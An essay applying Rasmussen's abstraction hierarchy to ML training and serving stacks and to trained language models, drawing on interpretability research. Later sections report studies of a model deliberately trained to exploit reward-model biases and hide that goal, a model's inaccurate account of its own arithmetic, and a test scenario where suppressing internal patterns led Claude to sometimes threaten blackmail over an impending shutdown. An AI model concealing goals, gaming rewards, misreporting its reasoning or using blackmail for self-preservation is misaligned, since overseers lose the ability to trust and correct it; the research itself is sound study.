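| Original name | Later name | Example from a home |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Functional purposes | Shelter and well-being |
| Abstract function | Values and priority measures | Income exceeds spending by a set amount each week |
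| Generalized function | Purpose-related functions | Meals, rest and housework |
| Physical function | Object-related processes | What the equipment can do, such as washing or heating |
| Physical form | Physical objects | The dishwasher and its position in the kitchen |

The second level changes most in an intentional system, where it contains the standards people use to judge how well they are doing and decide where to put their money and time. Suppose a household wants to save $500 a week. In normal weeks, its members follow simple rules, such as spending no more than $100 on groceries and $80 on recreation. Then a $60 medical bill arrives, and no rule covers it. Someone who knows the reason for the rules can work out that groceries and recreation together must come down from $180 to $120, and can choose how to divide the cut. Rasmussen wanted plant operators to do this kind of knowledge-based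 reasoning.

But the household can decide to save $440 this week, and the operator has no equivalent option. When a family misses its savings target, the accounts may contain a mistake, or the family may have changed its mind. A broken constraint is therefore much weaker evidence of a fault in an intentional system than in a causal one.

Naikar and colleagues tried to keep the parallel with physics by arguing that human values are fairly stable, so the concepts at this level can be assumed to follow conservation laws. This stretches the idea too far, because when enjoyment falls in a kitchen, there is no reason to expect it to rise somewhere else. The level contains both flows that must balance and targets that people would like to meet, and only the flows give an operator the kind of check that worked on the tank.

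People may also disagree about a system's purpose. Naikar and colleagues described a study by Burns and Vicente of the design of a nuclear control room. An ergonomist saw a console as a comfortable place to work, while a structural engineer saw a piece of furniture that had to be strong enough, so their goals for the same object differed widely. One remedy is to draw a separate hierarchy for each group. This makes the disagreement explicit, but it doesn't settle which group's purpose to use when judging whether something has gone wrong.

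### Why five levels?

Rasmussen changed his mind about the number of levels. In his 1979 report on mental models, he allowed that not every kind of system needs all the levels. According to Naikar and colleagues, he once suspected that the five levels might be a by-product of starting with thermodynamic systems, but later became convinced that they were necessary and sufficient. Vicente disagreed and saw no reason to expect the same five levels in every system.

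Most published hierarchies have five levels, though some have three or four. This is weaker evidence for Rasmussen's five levels than it seems, because Vicente advised analysts to consult examples in the literature, and people who learn from five-level examples will tend to produce more of them.

Naikar and colleagues thought the choice of levels should depend on the purpose of the analysis. An analyst of a home, in their view, could leave out the fourth level if it was enough to know which objects served which functions. In support they cited Lind, the critic who had complained about the lack of definitions. Lind had argued in 1992 that a good model is one that helps to solve a particular problem efficiently. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a single correct hierarchy.

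It also requires evidence that the hierarchy is useful. Australian defence researchers have used the hierarchy to compare competing designs for an early-warning aircraft and to work out what training fighter pilots need. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, reported that such projects had an impact in industry, but acknowledged that applications beyond display design still lacked empirical evaluation and that the method was hard to learn and to do well.

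Good results would not fully answer Lind's criticism. A design team can benefit from asking what a system is for, what must balance and what each part does, even if its members disagree about which level each answer belongs on. But Rasmussen's claim about unforeseen failures concerned what a person has to know, so to test it, researchers need to agree on what counts as knowledge of each level, at least for the system they are studying.

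## What would the levels be for an ML training and deployment stack?

Engineers have already fitted some software to the five levels. Lorin Hochstein's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) does this for Managed Delivery, a system that releases new versions of programs in stages. A program's owner might want each version to run in a test environment and then pass a *canary*, a trial with a small share of real users, before everyone gets it.

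The functional purpose of Managed Delivery is to move versions through these stages as the owner specified. For abstract function, Hochstein listed control loops, such as one that repeatedly checks whether a waiting version may go to the next stage. The generalized functions include a queue, a database and a workflow manager. Physical function covers the products that do these jobs, such as MySQL Aurora for the database. Physical form covers the source files, packaged programs and groups of machines that run them.

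Hochstein uses different levels for different questions. If a colleague asks how to add a canary, the answer is about what the system does. If an alarm fires because the rate of checks has dropped sharply, Hochstein first asks whether someone has just changed the code, which is a bottom-level question. Rasmussen's technicians took a similar shortcut when they began by replacing vacuum tubes. Starting with recent code changes is probably just as sensible, because they break a lot of software.

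This mapping is weakest at the second level. A control loop is a job the software does, so Rasmussen would probably have called it a generalized function. But one of Hochstein's loops checks whether the running version matches the newest allowed version. The two should match whatever software does the checking, and that requirement is much closer to the mass balance of a water tank.

Hochstein had not yet seen a display for software operators that made good use of the levels. Ready-made monitoring tools don't include a model of what a particular system is for, so each organisation would have to build the upper levels into its own displays.

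### Writing down the reasons

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had adapted the hierarchy to software much earlier. Her paper *Intent specifications* (2000) proposed a new structure for specifications, the documents that set out what a system must do. Her later paper *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017) lists this structure as the first of three applications of Rasmussen's ideas to engineering.

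Ordinary specifications describe what a system does and how, but often not why. Leveson's chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* explains that engineers may then have to repeat old analyses, at enormous expense, to find out whether a change is safe. An intent specification has seven levels. Five run from the system's purpose, through design principles, overall behaviour and detailed design, to the code and hardware. Leveson added project plans at the top and operating records at the bottom, which have no counterpart in Rasmussen's scheme.

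*Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) describes the levels as a means-ends hierarchy, like Rasmussen's. In its example, a spacecraft must not hit the ground at more than 10 metres per second. This rule links down to a speed sensor, and the sensor links back up to the rule, so an engineer can find out what the sensor is for.

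*An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, by Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, provides a longer example. It specifies the software that moves the base of a robot that waterproofed the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. One design principle requires the software to check the robot's position before each stretch of its route. The specification links this principle to the assumption that the base must stand still during a laser scanner reading, and records the reason, which is that the scanner's calculations cannot correct for movement. A programmer who wanted to save time by scanning on the move would learn from this why it wouldn't work.

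ML stacks also depend on assumptions that a programmer could easily break. For example, a model will perform badly if the serving software splits text differently from the training software.

### Other ways to divide up AI

Nobody appears to have published an abstraction hierarchy of a complete ML stack. The nearest is in Obolonkova's (2025) master's thesis, *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, which covers a system that uses the language model BERT to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The system's user is a personnel specialist who checks the predictions for bias. Transparency is at the top of the hierarchy, fairness checks and explanations are in the middle, and items of data are at the bottom. The hierarchy is about judging the model's results, so it is of little use to an engineer whose training run has stopped.

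For each occupation, Obolonkova's display shows the ratio of men to women and the ratio of the model's accuracy on men to its accuracy on women. It flags the occupation if either ratio is too far from 1. A ratio near 1 is a target, like the family's savings goal in the earlier example. If the data contain twice as many male pastors as female ones, the count may still be correct.

Serb and Prodromakis (2019), in *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence*, also propose five layers, which run from physics to goals and behaviour. But for most of their layers, the things in one layer make up the things in the next. Moving electrons make up electrical signals, many signals make up numbers, and many numbers make up meanings. This is closer to part-whole decomposition than to Rasmussen's levels.

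In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) came closer to Rasmussen's means-ends hierarchy. They borrowed three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the method, and the implementation. One of their examples is a program that learned to play Atari games. A critic who complains that the program doesn't know what a ball is could be objecting to its goal, which is only to score points, or to the kind of network that processes the screen, and each objection needs a different answer. For finding faults, though, Marr's lowest level is too coarse because it combines software with hardware, and there is no separate level for quantities that must balance.

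### A proposal for training and serving

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. It calculates the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. During serving, the weights stay fixed and the model generates answers one token at a time.

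The following hierarchy is a proposal, and another analyst might reasonably place some items differently.

| Level | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | A model that meets its specification, within budget | Useful, safe answers at a given speed and cost |
| Abstract function | Flows of data and gradients; many chips compute the same update as one chip would | Flows of requests and tokens; the served model gives the same probabilities as the trained one |
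| Generalized function | Filtering, tokenizing, optimizing, checkpointing | Tokenizing, routing, sampling |
| Physical function | How particular kernels, number formats, chips and networks carry out the training | How particular kernels, number formats, chips and networks produce the answers |
| Physical form | Data files, code versions, stored weights, machines and their locations | The copy of the weights on each machine, its software version and its location |

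*Functional purpose* is harder to define than it was for the water tank, because no instrument measures usefulness the way a thermometer measures temperature. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss software that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. That goal leaves open how early a warning has to come for the staff to act on it.

The *generalized function* level covers jobs that different programs could do. Filtering removes unwanted documents from the data, and tokenizing splits the rest into tokens. Optimizing turns gradients into changes to the weights. Checkpointing saves the weights at intervals so a crash does not destroy weeks of work. During serving, routing sends each request to a machine with room for it, and sampling picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities.

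If the storage system that holds the checkpoints fails, an engineer who thinks of checkpointing as writing to that system may stop the run. An engineer who thinks of it as keeping a recent copy of the weights somewhere safe might instead copy the weights into the memory of other machines, much as an operator might cool a plant with water from a fire hydrant.

This level covers the jobs the stack does, which are separate from the engineers' own work. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) divides that work into preparing data, experimenting, evaluating and deploying models, and monitoring them and responding to problems. Obolonkova compares a hierarchy to a map and a description of tasks to turn-by-turn directions. When engineers automate a task, however, it becomes part of the stack. Retraining is an example if a program retrains the model every night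 without anyone's help.

*Physical function* includes a lot of software. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A number format determines how many bits the chip uses for each number, and therefore how much it rounds. This level also covers what chips and networks do, including how fast they calculate or transmit data.

*Physical form* covers what you could find by inspecting the files and machines. The file that contains a kernel's code belongs to physical form, while the order in which the kernel adds up numbers belongs to physical function. Versions matter more here than in a boiler room, because two files with the same name can have different contents with no visible difference from outside.

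The stored weights connect the two columns of the table. Training exists to produce them, and serving uses them as a component. This resembles Amelink's stacked hierarchies, in which one controller's result is the next one's means. But in some kinds of training, the model has to generate the answers it learns from, so serving is also a means to training. The dependence is then circular, as in Lind's power plant, where a pump helps to make the electricity that drives it.

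### Many chips, one update

An engineer who uses thousands of chips usually wants the result that one enormous chip would have given. For each update to the weights, the stack takes a batch of text and divides it among the chips. A single chip would add up the gradients from all N tokens in the batch and take the average:

G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

When chips share the work, each can add up the gradients from its own tokens. If S₁ is the first chip's total and n₁ is its number of tokens, and so on for K chips, the combined average is

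G = (S₁ + … + S_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K)

The two results are equal because a sum does not depend on how anyone groups its terms.

A programmer can easily break this equality without noticing. Suppose one chip has 100 tokens with an average gradient of 2 for some weight, and another has 300 tokens with an average of 6. The correct average is (100 × 2 + 300 × 6) / 400, or 5. A programmer who averages the two chips' averages gets 4. Both chips work correctly, the program runs without an error message, and the model still learns, though not quite as its designers intended. An engineer who knew the equality could catch the mistake by comparing the results of running the same small batch on one chip and on several.

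Even a correct program may not give exactly equal results, because computers round. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits in their sums, but they add millions of numbers, and the order can change with the number of chips.

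### Where did the extra days go?

An engineer can check another balance with a pocket calculator. The arithmetic needed to train a model is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients takes about four more, because the software has to find how the error depends on both the weights and the values passed between layers. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

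For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose the engineers have 16,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the run should take about 984,000 seconds, or 11.4 days.

If the run actually takes 14 days, the 2.6-day difference needs an explanation. As with the two missing kilograms of water, several faults would produce the same discrepancy, and other readings can help tell them apart.

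| Explanation | Hours spent training | Tokens per second while training | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run kept stopping | 273 | 15.2 million | 15 trillion |
| The chips or the network were slow | 336 | 12.4 million | 15 trillion |
| The stack repeated some of its work | 336 | 15.2 million | 18.4 trillion |

Each explanation gives the engineer something different to check. If the run kept stopping, the logs should show when and why. If it was slow, one overheated chip could be responsible, because the others have to wait for it before every update. Repeated work suggests that the stack went back to old checkpoints after crashes, perhaps because it saved them too rarely. More than one explanation may apply, and the engineer can't identify the faulty machine from the balance alone, so they still have to look at the lower levels.

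The budget determines how much the answer matters. The extra time is about a million chip-hours, which would cost $2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

A run that took only 9 days should worry the engineers just as much. The chips cannot have done all that arithmetic in 9 days at the stated speed, so perhaps a filter removed more text than intended, or somebody switched to a coarser number format. A team that watched only the schedule and the bill would take the short run as good news.

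The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also assumes that every token uses every parameter, but some models route each token through a small part of the network. The name Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, indicates a model that has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Someone who put 30 billion into the formula would overestimate the training time by a factor of about ten.

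Serving has a similar balance, called Little's law. When traffic is steady, the number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. If 200 requests arrive every second and take 5 seconds each, about 1,000 should be in progress. If the monitor shows 1,500, some requests may be stuck. Software often calculates the average time only from finished requests, so both the average and the arrival rate could still look normal.

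### One model, two engines

The most important equality for serving is that the model should give the same probabilities it gave in training. Researchers have studied it closely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever scored well. Usually, a fast *inference engine*, such as vLLM, runs the model to generate answers, and a separate trainer calculates the gradients.

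The training and inference programs load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they use different kernels, add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they give different probabilities for the same token. The order of addition can also depend on how many requests a chip handles at once, so other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities behind an answer.

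*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap with a difference of logarithms:

δ = log(trainer's probability) − log(engine's probability)

If the two programs agree, δ is zero. In the experiments it was small on average but came close to 1 for a few tokens, where one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one example, the engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

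To find out whether these gaps were harmless rounding, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine that matches the trainer to the last bit by using the same kernels and a fixed order of addition. They then trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. With vLLM, the model's average score on the training problems rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, and its score on a separate set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the competition problems. Only the engine differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

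A further experiment, with a smaller model, shows how monitoring can miss this fault. The score dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while a standard measure of how far the model had moved from its previous version stayed close to its value in the healthy run. This was partly because the measure, in this set-up, compared the trainer's new probabilities with the trainer's old ones and did not involve the inference engine.

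### Five ways to break the equality

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists five causes of the mismatch that lie in the systems around the model. The paper does not use Rasmussen's levels, but the causes are easy to sort into them.

| Cause | Level | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The engine still has an older version of the weights | Physical form | Update its weights more often |
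| The engine's kernels or number formats differ from the trainer's | Physical function | Use kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, or more precise numbers |
| The engine samples from only the likeliest tokens but reports probabilities for all of them | Generalized function (sampling) | Report the probabilities it actually used |
| The trainer splits the finished text into different tokens | Generalized function (tokenizing) | Pass on the tokens instead of the text |
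| The stack discards answers because of their score, or puts off long ones | Generalized function (filtering) | Choose answers without regard to how they turned out |

An engineer can rule out the last three by setting up the stack carefully. To separate the other two, Li and colleagues add a calculation that does the same job as the thermometer in the tank. They run the trainer with the engine's weights. Suppose the logarithm of a token's probability is −1.0 for the trainer with its current weights, −1.3 for the trainer with the engine's older weights, and −1.4 for the engine. The total gap is 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from the older weights and 0.1 from the different arithmetic.

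The gap from arithmetic stays about the same throughout training, while the gap from old weights grows as the trainer updates its weights. Errors from old weights can also compound, because a distorted update moves the trainer's weights further from the engine's, which distorts the next update more.

Li and colleagues found that the best remedy depends on the cause. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. The untrained model solved 8.2 per cent of the test problems, and training without a mismatch raised this to 46.5 per cent. They then introduced each fault separately, either giving the engine coarse 8-bit numbers or never updating its weights.

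| Correction | Coarse numbers | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Score centering, which removes a steady bias | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Score centering combined with importance sampling, which gives tokens more or less weight according to the gap | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering alone repaired the first fault completely, but left the model barely better than untrained when the fault was old weights. An engineer who knew only that the probabilities disagreed could easily have used it on the wrong fault. This supports Rasmussen's view that people have to connect a broken constraint with its physical cause. The last row supports it less, because the combined correction did fairly well on both faults and could be used without a diagnosis. The models and training runs were very small, so the best correction for a large model might be different.

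### Design intentions and laws of nature

Mass is conserved in a water tank however the tank is built, but the equalities in an ML stack vary in how firmly they hold. The rule for combining gradients is a fact of arithmetic, although chips only approximate it. The formula for the number of training operations is an estimate. Engineers want an inference engine to give the same probabilities as the trainer, but nothing in mathematics or physics forces it to.

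This means that a failed check may not point to a fault. A slight disagreement between two engines may be only ordinary rounding, whereas if water goes missing from the tank, there is always something to find. An engineer therefore has to choose a tolerance, since no law of nature sets one. The VeXact experiments suggest that even a small average gap may be too much for reinforcement learning, though a person asking a chatbot for a recipe would probably never notice it.

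Engineers also break these equalities on purpose, just as the household could decide to save $440 instead of $500. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 8 bits, it takes up 70 and needs fewer chips, but its probabilities change. Engineers can also let an inference engine keep running with old weights so that it doesn't have to wait for new ones. VeXact restores the equality by fixing the order of addition, which makes it somewhat slower. Someone who finds a broken equality has to ask whether a colleague chose to break it, and the code may not contain the answer. A link to the reason, as in Leveson's specifications, would save them a search.

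In another respect, software is easier to check than a plant. The tank's flowmeters could miss a small leak, but a computer can determine in minutes whether two copies of a file match exactly. Engineers can't repeat a real reactor accident under identical conditions, but they can rerun the same batch and change one thing at a time, which is how VeXact isolated the mismatch.

However, none of these checks covers what the model has learned, which appears in the table only as a file of stored weights at the bottom. An inference engine could match the trainer to the last bit and still serve a model that gives dangerous medical advice, even if the data had arrived, the gradients had added up, and the run had taken 11.4 days.

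## Can the hierarchy describe a model that was trained, not designed?

An engineer who maintains the stack sees the trained model as one entry on the bottom row, a file of stored weights. But the model is also a system in its own right, which turns questions into answers. An analyst can describe it at five levels only by knowing what its parts are for.

In a designed system, somebody usually knows what each part is for. A tank has an outlet valve because a person put it there for a reason, and such reasons supply the hierarchy's means-ends links. The designers of a language model also have reasons for some of their choices. For example, they include *attention*, a mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research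 on the workings of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The weights start out random and training adjusts them automatically. Nobody picks the value of a particular weight, so no designer can say what it is for.

### Predicting a system from its purposes

In his 1979 report on mental models, Rasmussen argued that an observer cannot infer the functions of an adaptive or learning system directly from its anatomy, and will usually predict its behaviour better from its purposes. He had in mind what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called an intentional model.

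Dennett's best-known example is a chess-playing computer. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from the circuits or the program, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move. This method requires no knowledge of the program and works just as well for a different program of equal skill.

People predict one another in the same way. Rasmussen noted in 1983 that at work we guess what colleagues will do from their intentions and motives, never from their physiology. He thought this kind of model was also becoming more important for machines as control systems grew more complex.

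An intentional model specifies the system's purpose, which is the top level of the hierarchy, and skips most of the other levels. This works while the system functions properly, but assuming that a chess computer wants to win will not predict the blunders it makes with a faulty memory chip. The observer also needs to identify the system's purpose correctly. The maker of a chess computer can state that purpose, but the developers of a trained model can state only what they wanted. Training may have rewarded something slightly different, and the finished model may pursue something different from both.

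*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a model with a hidden goal, which Sam Marks and colleagues had built as a test case. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers and can be biased towards odd features in them. Marks and colleagues gave the language model fictional research about these biases, trained it to exploit some of them, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to exploit biases it had only read about. When asked for a one-line poem, it added a rhyme about the poem roughly 85 per cent of the time.

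An observer who assumed the model aimed to give users what they asked for would not have expected the extra rhyme. Someone who knew the hidden goal could have predicted it, even though nobody had trained the model to add it. So an observer can predict new behaviour from a system's purposes, as Rasmussen thought, but only by identifying those purposes correctly. Asking the model wouldn't have helped, because it had learned to keep the goal secret.

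Even when correctly identified, the model's purpose explained only part of its behavior. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which was another of the biases. Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer through the network and found that the hidden goal contributed only weakly. A direct association between recipes and chocolate, which training had probably reinforced, contributed more. The goal still mattered, because the model answered "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed it. An intentional model predicts chocolate whichever mechanism contributes more, but a developer who wanted to prevent the answer would need to know about the association as well as the goal.

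### Selection in place of a designer

The case for using all five levels on a trained model starts from biology. Nobody designed the heart, but a doctor can describe it at every level. The heart helps keep an animal alive, and for that it must deliver as much oxygen as the body uses. It delivers the oxygen by circulating blood, which is moved by contracting muscle. At the lowest level, the doctor can describe the shape and condition of the muscle and valves. In 1983 Rasmussen drew up similar levels for a whole person, from anatomy through physiology, psychological mechanisms and information processing to values and intentions. He held that reasons shape a system through selection, which can be natural selection or a designer's choices.

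Selection also separates functions from by-products. A heart thumps as well as pumps, but animals with hearts didn't survive because of the noise.

Lindsey and colleagues compare training with evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. Training keeps changes that reduce error, so a part of a network can exist for a reason nobody thought of. But that reason is only that the part helped during training, which doesn't guarantee that it helps the model's users.

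Networks also have by-products. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found strong connections between parts of a network that are never active at the same time. These connections do nothing, but on a wiring diagram they would look as important as any others. To find the connections that mattered, they had to add information about which parts were active together on real text. This supports Rasmussen's remark about anatomy. It also suggests that researchers can get around the problem by watching the network at work and interfering with it, as physiologists do with animals.

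Researchers call this work *mechanistic interpretability*. In Rasmussen's terms, they know the bottom level completely and have some idea of the top, and they are trying to recover the levels in between.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr developed his levels of analysis to explain vision, which, like a trained model, was not designed. He illustrated them with a designed object, the cash register. Hamrick and Mohamed later applied the levels to machine learning.

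The top level is the problem, meaning what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds instead of multiplying because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the items doesn't change the bill. The middle level is the algorithm, such as adding the digits column by column and carrying. The bottom level is the implementation, in gears or transistors.

| Marr | Rasmussen | A mechanical cash register |
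|---|---|---|
| Problem | Functional purpose | The customer pays the right amount |
| Problem | Abstract function | The total equals the sum of the prices |
| Algorithm | Generalized function | Adding columns, carrying |
| Implementation | Physical function | How one gear turns the next |
| Implementation | Physical form | The size, position and wear of the gears |

Marr's three levels may be enough to explain how a system succeeds, which was his aim. Rasmussen's finer divisions help more when someone has to find out why a system has failed.

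The bottom of either scheme is ambiguous for a trained model. The same weights can run on different chips and give nearly the same answers, so the chips belong to the stack that runs the model. In a hierarchy of the model alone, physical function is best understood as the calculations the network performs, and physical form as the stored weights.

Marr recommended starting with the problem, because an algorithm is easier to understand once you know what it is meant to compute. He compared studying only neurons to studying bird flight by looking only at feathers. Lindsey and colleagues prefer to start from inside the network with as few assumptions as possible, because training may produce mechanisms that nobody would guess. Addition is a good test of the two approaches because everyone knows the problem, and most people would guess that the algorithm involves carrying.

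### How a model adds 36 and 59

The model in this case was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so neurons are hard to treat as parts with distinct functions. Researchers therefore trained a substitute made of 30 million *features* to reproduce the neurons' output while keeping as few features as possible active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6.

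For a given question, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer. The result is an *attribution graph*, a map of the steps from question to answer. A full graph can have millions of links, so they removed the least influential parts and grouped similar features by hand. They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

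Given "36+59=", the model used two main routes at once. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95 without carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum to pick out the right one, and 92 is close enough.

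When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for this version of the question showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by whatever method reduced its error. An analyst who filled in the middle levels of the hierarchy by interviewing the model would have described the method taught in schools instead of the one the model used.

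The interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9, and barely changed the estimate of the answer's size. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while the same logic predicts 92. The graph seems to describe the two routes correctly but get some of the details wrong.

It also gives a reason for one of the steps. The model has features for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, much like entries in an addition table. Why doesn't it have a feature that simply detects the sum? Ameisen and colleagues show that the network's design rules this out. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and each of the two numbers makes its own contribution to that total. So for any feature,

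input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If a feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, both inputs on the left are above the threshold. At least one on the right must then be above it too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. The network needs an intermediate step, and the table entries provide it. This is a genuine means-ends link, although no designer intended it.

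The table entries also work as a generalized function, because the model uses them for more than explicit arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the entry for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

Addition is one of the method's successes. The researchers estimated informally that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. In a separate test on a smaller model, the largest set of features produced the same next token as the original network only half the time, on prompts picked to exclude the easiest tokens. The graphs also take attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word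 to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues warned that finding nothing wrong with a model using this method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Reading the steps in between

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that carry intermediate results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models reason in several steps.

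The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how the researchers found them. At each position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, its *state*, which every layer reads and updates. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the state there would affect the final state, from which the model chooses its words:

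J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

J is an average over a thousand pieces of text and all later positions. Multiplying the current state by J, then converting the result into words as the model normally does, gives a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Because J is an average, the list shows what the state generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one sentence.

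In one experiment, researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the network, "spider" appeared on the list, although neither the sentence nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. One internal pattern therefore served at least four ends, which is the many-to-many mapping that Rasmussen expected between levels.

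These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed the most active ones throughout, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but it could hardly solve any multi-step problems. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish text, it called the language French but kept writing in good Spanish, so the method misses most of what produces fluent Spanish.

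The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. Their commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gives another example of what stays outside the readable patterns. A language model has to track how many characters it has written on a line to know when the line should end, but this count doesn't appear among those patterns unless the task calls for it. People are similar, since they often invent explanations for things they did without thinking. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an openly available model.

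The method is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It shows results more clearly than the procedures that produce them. Seeing "spider" on the list is like reading a gauge on the pipe between two machines, from which an engineer can learn what the first machine has delivered but not how it works.

One experiment bears on the top level. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it handled a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" had appeared on the list before it wrote anything, and when the researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing them may have disturbed Claude in other ways too. Still, an intentional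 model depends on inferring a system's aims correctly, and anyone who inferred Claude's aims from its good behaviour in the test would have been too confident.

Researchers also disagree about what the parts are. The addition example depends on features, which researchers adopted because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. But *ADAG* (2026) cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits built from plain neurons involve about as few parts as circuits built from learned features. If so, two analysts could reasonably divide the same network into different parts, much as the two naval teams did with their ships. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes having language models do the slow work of labelling features. That would make graphs easier to produce, but it wouldn't settle which parts to label. Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods are known to be adequate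 for the failures that matter most for safety, and point to recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

### Which levels can an analyst fill in?

Whether the hierarchy can describe a trained model depends on the behaviour. The table compares three behaviours, and its entries are judgements based on the experiments so far. For the third, Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model for one more symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although the question didn't name the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite, which would point to a problem such as an inflamed gallbladder.

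| Level | Adding two numbers | Legs of the animal that spins webs | A textbook diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Give the right sum | Give the right number | Help the patient; whether the model aims at this is uncertain |
| Abstract function | The answer equals the sum | The answer matches the animal described | No simple relation that every good answer satisfies |
| Generalized function | Estimate the size, find the last digit, combine them | Identify the animal, recall its legs | Recognise likely conditions, choose a symptom that would confirm one |
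| Physical function | Many of the features, but not what directs attention | Which patterns carry "spider", but little about how they arise | Some of the features, among many others with unclear roles |
| Physical form | Every weight | Every weight | Every weight |
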